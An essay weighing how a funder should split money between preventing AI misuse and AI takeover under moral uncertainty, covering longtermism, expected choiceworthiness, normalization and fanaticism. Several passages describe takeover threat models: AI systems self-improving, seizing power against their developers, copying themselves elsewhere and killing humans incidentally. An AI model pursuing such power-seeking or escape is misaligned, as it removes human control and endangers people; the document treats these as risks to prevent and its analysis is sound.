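# Ranking AI Misuse and AI Takeover Under Uncertainty Between Longtermist and Present-Generation Ethics

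## How the two moral views rank AI misuse and AI takeover

AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, in which people deliberately use it to do harm, such as making a pathogen, or through takeover, in which AI systems gain control from humanity against its will and keep it. How governments, companies and charitable funders should divide their money between preventing the two depends partly on facts, such as how likely each disaster is and how far a given sum would lower the odds. It also depends on whose lives count. Some people give weight mainly to those alive now, while others give full weight to every generation that a catastrophe would prevent from existing. These views can lead to opposite rankings of misuse and takeover, so a funder who finds both plausible needs a way to combine them.

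### The risks and the moral views

Misuse covers a wide range of harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, groups cyberattacks, the development of weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and others) and other uses of AI to cause mass harm in a single category. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome in that category by 2030 above 10%, even if governments and organizations take cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify. For threats to humanity as a whole, the main worry is engineered pathogens, because they spread without further effort from the attacker.

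The usual takeover story starts with an AI of roughly human ability that designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds us. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats to one's survival, so such a system would have reason to eliminate humans or suppress them permanently. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover more narrowly, as AIs seizing effectively all power while going egregiously against their developer's intentions and outside the control of any human group. Power gained through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour doesn't count. This definition doesn't require anyone to die. A dictator who uses AI to rule forever is a borderline case, which counts as misuse because a human is in charge but whose effect on the future looks much like that of takeover.

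On the present-generation view, only (or almost only) effects on people alive now count. A common reason for this view is that someone who never exists cannot lose anything. On the longtermist view, effects on future generations count fully, so most of what is at stake in an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth) lies in the far future. There are intermediate positions, such as counting effects on the next few generations but no later ones, but the disagreement is easiest to see at the extremes.

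The best-known philosophical case for the longtermist view is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend money that it can direct to any cause, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good then than in the near future. They take the far future to start about a century from now, and they judge how much good an option does by the information available when one decides.

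The argument depends on the future being very large and on our having some way to affect it. Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios to estimate its size. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, with ten billion lives per century for ten thousand centuries, there are 10^14 lives to come. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, there are 10^45. An average over such scenarios depends almost entirely on the largest ones. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans settle the galaxy at full capacity adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 lives, and their low estimate is 10^18. Their "restricted" estimate, which assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds, is 10^14.

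They argue that we can affect the future in lasting ways because some conditions, once the world enters them, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and humanity's survival is another if its expected lifespan is as long as they think. Most consequences of what we do now will fade, but the effects of shifting the odds between two such persistent states do not. On the restricted estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. For comparison, they assume that malaria nets save one life per $4,000. The problem of fanaticism is whether small probabilities of enormous value should settle a choice in this way.

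A funder comparing misuse with takeover faces both factual and moral uncertainty. Virologists, historians and forecasters can make progress on the factual question of whether an engineered pandemic would leave enough survivors to rebuild. But someone could know everything about the pandemic and still be unsure whether the people who would otherwise have been born are part of the loss. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral view is right. Philosophers often express it as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a funder might have a credence of 0.4 in one moral view and 0.6 in its rival.

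### Why the rankings can part

Suppose a misuse disaster kills 800 million people, a tenth of everyone alive, and the survivors rebuild. For the present generation, this would be among the worst things that could happen. Counting deaths alone, it is a tenth as bad as extinction, so a present-generation funder should worry as much about a 10% chance of it as about a 1% chance of extinction. If future people also count, even the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives makes the disaster only about 1/125,000 as bad as extinction, because it still kills 800 million people while extinction loses all those future lives. No realistic difference in likelihood could offset that ratio, so a longtermist mainly asks whether humanity could recover.

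Humanity seems more likely to recover from misuse than from takeover. Hutchinson (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Humanity is fairly resilient to large shocks, even those that kill the vast majority of people. Human attackers also mostly have goals that are easier to achieve with other humans around, whereas an AI with alien goals might deliberately remove us. And takeover, as defined, means that the AI systems keep control. Longtermists have therefore usually ranked takeover above misuse.

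It is less obvious that misuse comes first on the present-generation view. Redwood Research guesses in its notes that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Half of humanity is four billion people, five times the toll of the disaster just imagined. Misuse therefore comes first on this view only if it is at least five times as likely as takeover, or easier to prevent, or some combination of the two.

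The available forecasts only partly answer how likely AI misuse is to kill hundreds of millions of people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if language models reach certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The leading generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A fivefold rise is serious, but 100,000 deaths is far fewer than hundreds of millions, and the study's headline question does not measure how often an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would go on to kill hundreds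 of millions.

Forecasts of much larger disasters tend to group the causes together. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, covered AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, without separating misuse from takeover. A 2022 forecasting tournament covered engineered pathogens separately, but did not require that AI play a part. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for such a catastrophe as 3% among biorisk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. The 2022 forecasts predate today's models by several generations, and they neither show nor rule out that misuse is five times likelier than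 takeover.

Timing somewhat raises the priority of misuse on the present-generation view. In the rapid-progress scenario of the 2026 survey, the median expert puts the risk at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so about half of the century's risk falls after 2050, when many people now alive will have died of other causes. If misuse requires less capable AI than takeover does, it will come sooner and threaten more of the people this view counts.

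### A funder with $100 million

The numbers below are made up to illustrate the conflict and are not estimates. A funder has $100 million and a credence of 0.4 in the longtermist view and 0.6 in the present-generation view. The money can go to misuse work, takeover work, or security work that helps against both, such as guarding advanced models so that criminals cannot steal them and the models cannot copy themselves elsewhere.

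| Use of the $100 million | Present lives saved (expected) | Future lives saved (expected) | Rescaled score, present-generation view | Rescaled score, longtermist view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse work | 80,000 | 1 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Takeover work | 40,000 | 50 billion | 0 | 1 |
| Security work | 72,000 | 40.2 billion | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Misuse work ranks first on the present-generation view, by two to one, while takeover work ranks first on the longtermist view, by fifty to one. Security work ranks second on both.

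The last two columns put each view's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, with the remaining option in proportion. For security work, the present-generation score is (72,000 − 40,000) / (80,000 − 40,000) = 0.8, and the longtermist score is (40.2 − 1) / (50 − 1) = 0.8, in billions of lives. (A longtermist counts present lives too, but adding them changes the score by less than one part in a million.) Takeover work scores 0 on the present-generation view even though it saves 40,000 people, because 0 marks only the worst of the three options. This rescaling is a form of normalization, which stops a moral view from getting more influence merely because its numbers are larger. Whether a funder should normalize at all is a separate and important question.

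The stipulated benefits to people alive today are optimistic. At $4,000 a life, $100 million spent on malaria nets would save 25,000 people, and all three options beat that even if the future counts for nothing. The longtermist column is more conservative. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for work on AI risk imply that $100 million does as much good as saving 100 million future lives on their restricted estimate, a trillion on their low estimate and 10^18 on their main one. The stipulated 50 billion falls between the restricted and low estimates.

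### Testing the usual longtermist ranking

The fifty-to-one ratio in the table reflects the standard longtermist view that misuse leaves survivors and takeover destroys the future. Both claims are open to challenge.

Misuse could end in extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill take that possibility seriously. But on their numbers, $100 spent on AI risk does about 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on preparing for pandemics. A factor of about 22 comes from the risks themselves. They assign at least a 0.1% chance this century to an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction, and about 1 in 22,000 to an extinction-level pandemic, natural or man-made. The remaining factor of roughly 250 comes from costs. They assume that cutting the AI risk by 1% would take $1 billion of targeted spending, while cutting the pandemic risk by 1% would take $250 billion of general spending on health systems. They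 describe the pandemic figure as very conservative, and it is not the cost of a programme aimed at engineered pathogens. If such a programme could achieve the same 1% cut for $1 billion, the advantage of AI work would shrink to a factor of about 22.

The risk estimates are no firmer. Greaves and MacAskill cite published estimates of the probability of an extinction-level pandemic that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. At the highest estimate, and with equal costs, pandemic work would be twenty times as valuable as AI work, though they set aside the method behind that estimate as flawed. Metaculus forecasters do not treat near-extinction as negligible either. In a companion question to *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?* (2024), they gave a 7% chance that a global biological catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the population by 95% or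 more. A committed longtermist could therefore still put misuse first. Longtermism holds that recoverability matters most, but it does not determine which risk is harder to recover from, how likely each is or what prevention costs.

The assumption that takeover kills everyone may also be wrong, for reasons given in Redwood Research's notes. If AIs held all power and had no motive to keep us alive, their industrial expansion would probably kill us as a by-product. But even a very slight motive might be enough to save us, because sparing us would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. That motive could come from the AIs' own preferences or from trade with others who care whether humans survive. The notes estimate about a 70% chance that such small motives exist and are sufficient. Many of the expected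 deaths have other causes, such as AIs killing people to make seizing power easier.

William MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, is even more confident, putting the chance that the human species survives this century after losing control at perhaps 80% or more. Others find this far too hopeful. One reader who responded to the Redwood notes put the chance that AIs would care about us even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

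Redwood Research's notes suggest that, on typical worldviews, moderate disagreements of this kind should not change what people do. That seems right for a longtermist, because if an AI takes over and preserves only a few million humans, humanity has still lost its future. It is much less clear for a present-generation funder, because the death toll of a takeover could decide the ranking. If the table's figure of 40,000 present lives assumes that half of humanity dies in a takeover, the figure rises to 80,000 for a funder who thinks everyone dies, and misuse work loses its lead. For a funder who thinks a quarter of humanity dies, the figure falls to 20,000 and the lead doubles.

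A harder question for longtermists is how much value the AIs themselves have. Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or otherwise, and they expect a future under AI rule to be populous, since large projects need many workers. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill argues that AI goes on to settle the stars in essentially all takeover scenarios, so preventing takeover is about "who we want to guide the future" and does little to determine whether there is a long future. On this view, the loss from takeover is the difference in value between a future that humans guide and one that AIs guide.

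Let a be the value of the AI-guided future as a fraction of the human-guided one. The table's figure of 50 billion assumes that a is zero, and the general figure is 50 billion × (1 − a). If a is one half, takeover work still beats misuse work by twenty-five to one, and the two are level only when a reaches 0.98. If the AIs' future would contain more suffering than happiness, a is negative and the case for preventing takeover is stronger. The ranking in the example therefore holds even if we are fairly optimistic about AI successors, though a ranking with a narrower lead might not. Extinction by pathogen might not eliminate all of the future's value either, since MacAskill thinks that technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remains habitable.

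The uncertainty about a is partly factual, because we don't know whether such AIs would be conscious or what they would do with the galaxy. It is also partly moral, because funders who agree entirely about the importance of future generations may still disagree about how much these AIs' lives would matter.

### Is an OK outcome enough?

Treating recovery as a yes-or-no matter goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, and count a future as OK so long as no existential catastrophe happens in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is an argument against this rule by people who accept that the far future matters most. It starts by splitting the value of an action in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the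 future if humanity does avoid it. Write b for a baseline on which one wastes the money and x for the action. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the gain from acting is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the value the action adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second is the value it adds or removes by changing how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. Maxipok leaves out the second term.

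In the paper's main example, which concerns misuse, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The first term is therefore 0.01 × K_b and the second is −0.05 × K_b, for a net loss of 4% of the value of the future. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government. A longtermist who considers both terms would reject it, and would want to know how much surveillance and central power any measure against misuse would bring.

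Ignoring the second term would be harmless if possible futures fell into two clusters, one almost worthless and one very good, with little in between and no way to move outside them. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons for believing this. One is that any decent civilization might eventually converge on a near-best form, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to learn it. Another is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving societies would approach. There seems to be no matching limit on how bad a future can be, though, so bad futures would still differ greatly from one another. A third is that the best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it have any significant value. The paper takes no position on this last claim, but points out that even if it is true, different groups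 might divide up the resources of space and only some might put their share to the best use, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

This matters for misuse in two ways. First, a disaster with survivors is no longer judged only by the lives it takes. If the society that rebuilds is permanently 5% worse than the one it replaced (an illustrative figure), the disaster is a twentieth as bad as extinction, whereas counting deaths alone made it 1/125,000 as bad. Second, the dictator on the border between the two risks could have a rule as lasting as an AI's. In February 2026, MacAskill asked participants at a gathering of people who work on existential risk to rank causes, and he reported the results in the discussion under Hutchinson's post. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and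 MacAskill warned of selection bias, but the group ranked a form of misuse above takeover even though most of them presumably have longtermist sympathies.

Hutchinson is unsure whether effects like these really last. People have often tried to shape the distant future and failed, and dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could change this, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, check the copies for drift and enforce a constitution indefinitely. That reply gives the doubt too little weight, since the same technology will also upset existing balances of power in ways nobody can foresee. But if nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, longtermists should maximize the survival of civilization descended from ours. The paper observes that this gives no reason to work on AI alignment, because a civilization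 of AIs would be such a descendant even if every human being were dead. A longtermist who shares Hutchinson's doubt would therefore rank the engineered pathogen above AI takeover.

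## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and how longtermism can swamp other views

A funder who finds both moral views plausible could treat the disagreement between them as one more thing to be unsure about, and weigh it the way people weigh uncertain facts. This is the idea behind maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, expressed as a number. For each option, the funder multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. For an option A,

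EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ × CWₙ(A),

where Cᵢ is the credence in moral view i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. The funder with $100 million needs only two terms, one for the longtermist view with a weight of 0.4 and one for the present-generation view with a weight of 0.6.

### Why treat moral doubt like factual doubt?

Expected utility theory, the standard rule for factual uncertainty, ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their possible results. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues that moral uncertainty calls for the same rule. We can divide the things we are unsure about in many ways, such as into necessary and contingent truths, or into biology and everything else. None of these distinctions changes how we should decide, so it would be arbitrary to give only moral questions a separate rule.

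It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also necessarily what it is, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

MacAskill and Ord's best argument concerns people who can't tell what kind of doubt they have. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. Funders who wonder how bad it would be for AIs to inherit the future are in the same position, and it would be strange if their budget depended on which kind of doubt they had.

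Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* divides this reasoning into two premises. The first is that we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, and the second is that maximizing expected value is the right response to factual uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord firmly defend only the first. If a more cautious rule turns out to be right for factual uncertainty, they would adopt it for moral uncertainty too. Any problem with maximizing expected value in ordinary decisions is therefore also a problem for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

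Kaczmarek and Lloyd object instead that MEC almost never leaves anyone a choice. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five strangers and you can stop it only by sacrificing your legs. According to common-sense morality, you may do this but don't have to. Under MEC, you must choose whichever option scores higher, so unless the two tie exactly, you are either required to sacrifice your legs or forbidden to, however confident you are that morality leaves it up to you. Kaczmarek and Lloyd would score the reasons that require an act separately from those that merely justify it.

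This could matter to a funder who thinks that we may favour the living but are not obliged to. If misuse work and takeover work are equally choiceworthy on that view, any credence in longtermism makes takeover work the better choice under MEC. But the objection is much stronger for people asked to give up their own legs than for a foundation choosing between two ways of helping others, because the foundation gives up the same $100 million either way.

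### Acting on the most credible view

The simplest rival to MEC is to act on the moral view one finds most credible, which MacAskill and Ord call My Favourite Theory. The funder in the example has a credence of 0.6 in the present-generation view, so under this rule all the money goes to misuse work. One advantage is that the funder doesn't have to compare what a life is worth on one view with what it is worth on the other.

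Its main weakness is that its answer depends on how the funder divides up moral views. Suppose the funder notices that the present-generation view comes in two versions, one on which all deaths are equally bad and one on which a death is worse the younger the victim. Both versions rank misuse work first, and the funder gives each a credence of 0.3. The longtermist view, at 0.4, is now the favourite, so the whole budget moves to takeover work, even though the funder's credence that misuse work is better is still 0.6. Splitting the longtermist view in the same way would move the money back.

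Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose treating two views as one only if we are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply that this splits almost every view into many slightly different ones. Someone might have a 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Under the rule, this person must follow utilitarianism even when the act is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

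A natural repair is to choose the option most likely to be right, however one divides up the views. For the funder, this is again misuse work, which has a 0.6 probability of being right. But following this rule repeatedly can leave someone with a worse option than they started with. MacAskill and Ord describe a person with nearly equal credence in three moral views who swaps option A for B, B for C and C for A′. Two of the three views support each swap, yet A′ is worse than A on all three.

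Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor, Susan, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, while half the dose would give either one 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. On either view, splitting the dose is slightly worse than the best option, so neither rule allows it. But splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, against 50 for giving the whole dose to either patient. Splitting seems plainly right, since each alternative has a 50% chance of being a grave wrong.

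Like the split dose, security work comes second on both moral views, so a funder following either rule would never pay for it. Whether MEC would support it depends on how the funder compares choiceworthiness across the two views.

### Putting moral views on a common scale

MEC adds numbers from different moral views, so those numbers must use the same unit. Most views don't specify one. If we multiply all of a view's numbers by a thousand, it still ranks every option and every gamble as before, but its influence on the MEC total grows a thousandfold. Sceptics conclude that no comparison between views is possible. MacAskill and Ord accept that MEC doesn't apply where there is no common unit, but they think some comparisons are obvious. For example, if two people agree about all of ethics except that one gives no weight to Richard Nixon's welfare, everyone else's welfare has the same value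 on both views.

This approach uses something that two views agree about to set the unit. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply it to nearly the same pair of views as the funder's: a form of utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now, and one that counts everyone. The two agree about any choice that affects only present people, so it is natural to say that saving a present life has the same value on both.

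Cases on which two theories agree don't always give a single exchange rate between them. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. Both agree that if we can give two 16-year-olds nine more years each, saving the second adds as much value as saving the first. If we use that agreement to set a common unit, nine utilitarian units equal √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. But if the two people are 64, nine utilitarian units equal √73 − √64, or about 0.54 prioritarian units. The number of utilitarian units per prioritarian unit nearly doubles just because the people are older. The longtermist and present-generation views avoid this problem as long as they value present lives in the same way in every case.

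A structural approach compares views using only the pattern of their numbers, regardless of what the views are about. The rescaled scores in the earlier table do this by giving every view the same gap between its best and worst options. This works even for views with nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues recommend a structural method that equalizes the variance of each view's numbers for decisions where no real comparison exists, but they deny that it shows how views actually compare.

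In the running example, the rescaled scores treat a gap of 40,000 lives on the present-generation view as equal to a gap of 49 billion on the longtermist view. One living person therefore counts about 1.2 million times less on the longtermist view than on the present-generation view. A funder who came to believe that future generations matter would also have to conclude that saving someone alive today was a million times less important than it had seemed, which is not what people mean when they say that longtermism has persuaded them.

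MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale, on which moral views differ in absolute strength as well as in how they rank options. Someone who used to put family before strangers, and now cares about everyone equally, may have come to care more about strangers or less about family. Either change produces the same rankings, but more is at stake after the first. On this approach, many present-generation views share the same rankings but differ in how much weight they give a present life. The funder can spread credence over them without having to find a single correct exchange rate.

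### The $100 million on the scale of lives saved

Let saving one present life be worth one unit on both moral views, and saving one future life be worth one unit on the longtermist view and nothing on the present-generation view. Present lives then count in full whichever view is right, and the formula simplifies to

EC = present lives saved + (credence in longtermism × future lives saved).

| Use of the $100 million | Present lives saved | 0.4 × future lives saved | Expected choiceworthiness |
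|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover work | 40,000 | 20 billion | about 20 billion |
| Security work | 72,000 | 16.08 billion | about 16 billion |
| Misuse work | 80,000 | 0.4 billion | about 0.4 billion |

Takeover work ranks first, and if each dollar does as much good as the last, it gets all the money. With diminishing returns, the funder might split the budget, but the numbers of future lives would still determine how it is split. The funder's 0.6 credence in the present-generation view has almost no influence on the outcome.

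The ranking changes only at very low credences in longtermism. Takeover work saves 9.8 billion more future lives than security work but 32,000 fewer present ones, so it ranks first as long as the credence exceeds 32,000 / 9.8 billion, or about 1 in 300,000. Even a funder who was 99.99% sure of the present-generation view would therefore spend everything on preventing takeover. At lower credences, security work ranks first until the credence drops below about 1 in 5 million, where misuse work ranks first.

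The size of the stipulated figures doesn't affect the outcome much either. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate would make the benefit of takeover work 500 times smaller than in the table, but dividing all the future figures by 500 raises the threshold only to about 1 in 600.

### Greaves and Ord on large populations

The example reflects a general pattern. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) study what happens when someone applies expected value to rival views about how good it is for more, fewer or different people to exist. They focus on the Total View, one common basis for longtermism, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being of everyone past, present and future. Some rival views average well-being over everyone who ever lives, others give less weight to each additional person, and others count only people who already exist.

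In Greaves and Ord's extinction scenario, an action would slightly improve the lives of the present generation but might also wipe out humanity. On the Total View, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the possible future population grows. The rival views may favour the risky action, but only by a bounded amount. Depending on the view, this is because average welfare is bounded, additional people add less and less value, or future people don't count. However low one's credence in the Total View, it therefore determines the choice once the possible future population is large enough. This holds for any exchange rate between the views that doesn't change with population size. Greaves and Ord say that the Total View "overpowers" the others.

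They also check whether realistic populations are large enough, using the value of present lives as the common scale. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, or 7 × 10^13 future lives. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its well-being, equivalent to seven million lives, to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which would save 700 million lives in expectation. On the Total View, the net gain is 693 million lives, 99 times the loss on a view that counts only present people. A credence of about 1% in the Total View is therefore enough to favour the sacrifice. If humanity could settle 100,000 planets, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 100 million.

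Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or something close to it, since every known alternative also has troubling implications. That seems reasonable, and the 0.4 in the running example is far higher. But their result covers only views that rank every pair of outcomes, never rank them in a circle, and give them numerical values. It excludes the view, held by some people who reject longtermism, that creating a happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as not creating one. Greaves and Ord call such limits a serious restriction.

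Extending the result to misuse and takeover also raises two difficulties. First, Greaves and Ord weigh a benefit today against the risk of extinction, whereas misuse work and takeover work both protect present and future people. The Total View can therefore dominate the choice only if the two options differ in how much they do for the future. They differ by 49 billion lives in the example, but almost any difference would be enough, because misuse work would overtake takeover work only if it came within 100,000 of takeover work's 50 billion future lives. Second, the argument shows which moral view will decide the choice, but not which risk ranks higher under that view. If someone's longtermist calculation favoured work on engineered pathogens, MEC would favour misuse work just as strongly.

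The other difficulty is the value of the AIs' own lives if they take over and fill the galaxy. Greaves and Ord discuss views on which an additional life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds some critical level. Like the Total View, these views have stakes that grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that someone with 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α should act as if they had 50% credence in a single view with critical level α/5.

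If the AIs' lives are barely worth living, an enormous population of them is much better than extinction on the Total View, but much worse on a view with a high critical level. A longtermist who held the second view would worry more about takeover than about a pathogen that killed everyone. A larger population raises the stakes equally on both views, so which view prevails depends on one's credence in each and on how well the AIs' lives go, not on the size of the population.

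### Swamping and fanaticism

Longtermism can decide the funder's choice even when the funder has little credence in it. This is an example of swamping, where one moral view determines the combined verdict because its stakes are much larger. Fanaticism about unlikely outcomes is easy to confuse with swamping because it also multiplies a small number by a huge one, but there the small number is the probability that an action makes a difference, not the credence in a moral view.

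The table's 50 billion expected future lives could come from a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a future with 10^14 lives, or from a 1 in 20 trillion chance of saving one with 10^24. Grants with either chance get the same score under MEC, and both beat misuse work at a credence in longtermism of 1 in 1,000. Longtermism swamps other views in both cases, but only the second grant relies on a minuscule chance of success. Becoming certain of longtermism would end the swamping, because there would be no other view left to swamp, but the second grant would still have only a 1 in 20 trillion chance of success.

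The two problems overlap when someone has a tiny credence in a moral view with unlimited stakes. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has a 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is therefore minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinitely bad possibilities, so the formula gives no answer.

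MacAskill and Ord reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for factual uncertainty, since there is some chance of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. A solution to that problem should also solve Doug's. This is a fair defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act before there is a solution.

Greaves and Ord argue that their result about extinction is more like buying insurance than giving in to a mugger. Insuring a house is sensible even if the chance of ever making a claim is below 1%, but it would be foolish to hand your wallet to an unarmed stranger who promises a reward so large that the expected value is favourable. They think the extinction case resembles insurance because a credence of 1% or more in the Total View is not absurdly small, and because most people already think human extinction would be terrible.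 This seems right about the funder's moral uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the grant itself has more than a tiny chance of changing anything.

Greaves and Ord admit that another consequence of their approach looks more like Pascal's mugging. The Total View implies that for any flourishing population there is a better one, much larger, in which every life is barely worth living. Most people find this repugnant. Given even the slightest credence in the Total View or its relatives, maximizing expected value leads to almost the same conclusion, except that the lives are barely above the combined critical level. Greaves and Ord would modify their approach only for extreme cases and keep it for ordinary ones, just as people can reject Pascal's mugging and still insure their houses.

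### Is swamping a mistake?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that swamping is often the correct response to high stakes. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did extensive calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been absurd to treat the end of the world as less bad to give the other hypotheses more influence. On this argument, if far more is at stake when longtermism is true, the funder's decision should reflect that.

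The analogy is weakest in assuming a common scale. A death is equally bad whether or not the atmosphere can burn, so uncertainty about Teller's hypothesis didn't affect how to compare the outcomes. People with different moral views disagree partly about that comparison. Suppose that saving a present life matters k times as much on the present-generation view as on the longtermist view. The calculations so far have used k = 1. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, security work overtakes takeover work when k reaches about 200,000, and misuse work ranks first when k passes about 3.3 million.

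A k of 200,000 is hard to believe. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss as implausible a version of prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country a million times as much as utilitarianism does. But the universal scale they favour allows the funder some credence in very large values of k, and the ranking depends on the average. If 1% of the funder's credence in the present-generation view goes to a version with a k of 100 million, the average is about a million and security work ranks first. Swamping can therefore work against longtermism too, through a version of the present-generation view that hardly anyone believes. Greaves and Ord call such views "hysterical" and suggest having very low credence in them. To keep this version from swamping longtermism, the funder would have to give it less than about 0.2% of their credence in the present-generation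 view. That limit falls as k grows, and equally inflated versions of longtermism would push the ranking the other way.

Greaves and Ord write that "all bets are off" once one adopts a structural scale. Whether the Total View still overpowers its rivals depends on details such as whether one equalizes the range or the variance, and whether one uses only the options at hand or a wider set. The rescaled scores for the $100 million equalize the range over three options, which is equivalent to setting k at about 1.2 million, and on that scale MEC ranks security work first.

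The value of a present life is still the best common scale for these two views, because they agree on it. A funder who accepts that scale but won't put everything into takeover work has to give up MEC or change how it handles extreme values. Greaves and Ord don't consider it unreasonable to reject expected value for moral uncertainty on these grounds. But anyone who does so and still uses it for factual uncertainty has to explain why it should matter to Sophie whether her doubt about the chicken is moral or factual.

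## Proposals for limiting fanaticism within expected choiceworthiness

On the scale of lives saved, MEC gives all $100 million to takeover work unless the funder's credence in longtermism is almost zero. Many philosophers want to keep averaging over moral views but prevent the views with the largest numbers from always determining the result. Some would rescale each view's numbers. Others would use a remedy from decision theory, where tiny chances of enormous payoffs have long caused the same problem. MacAskill and colleagues expect such a remedy to work because they treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that it will work and argues that rescaling fails.

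### Giving each view an equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed normalizing by range, from 0 for each view's worst option to 1 for its best, as in the rescaled scores for the $100 million. Weighting those scores by credence gives

security work: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8
misuse work: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
takeover work: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Security work gets all the resources because it comes close to the top on both views. If it is unavailable, misuse work gets them all. With only two options left, each view's full weight goes to the option it ranks higher, so the result follows the view with more credence.

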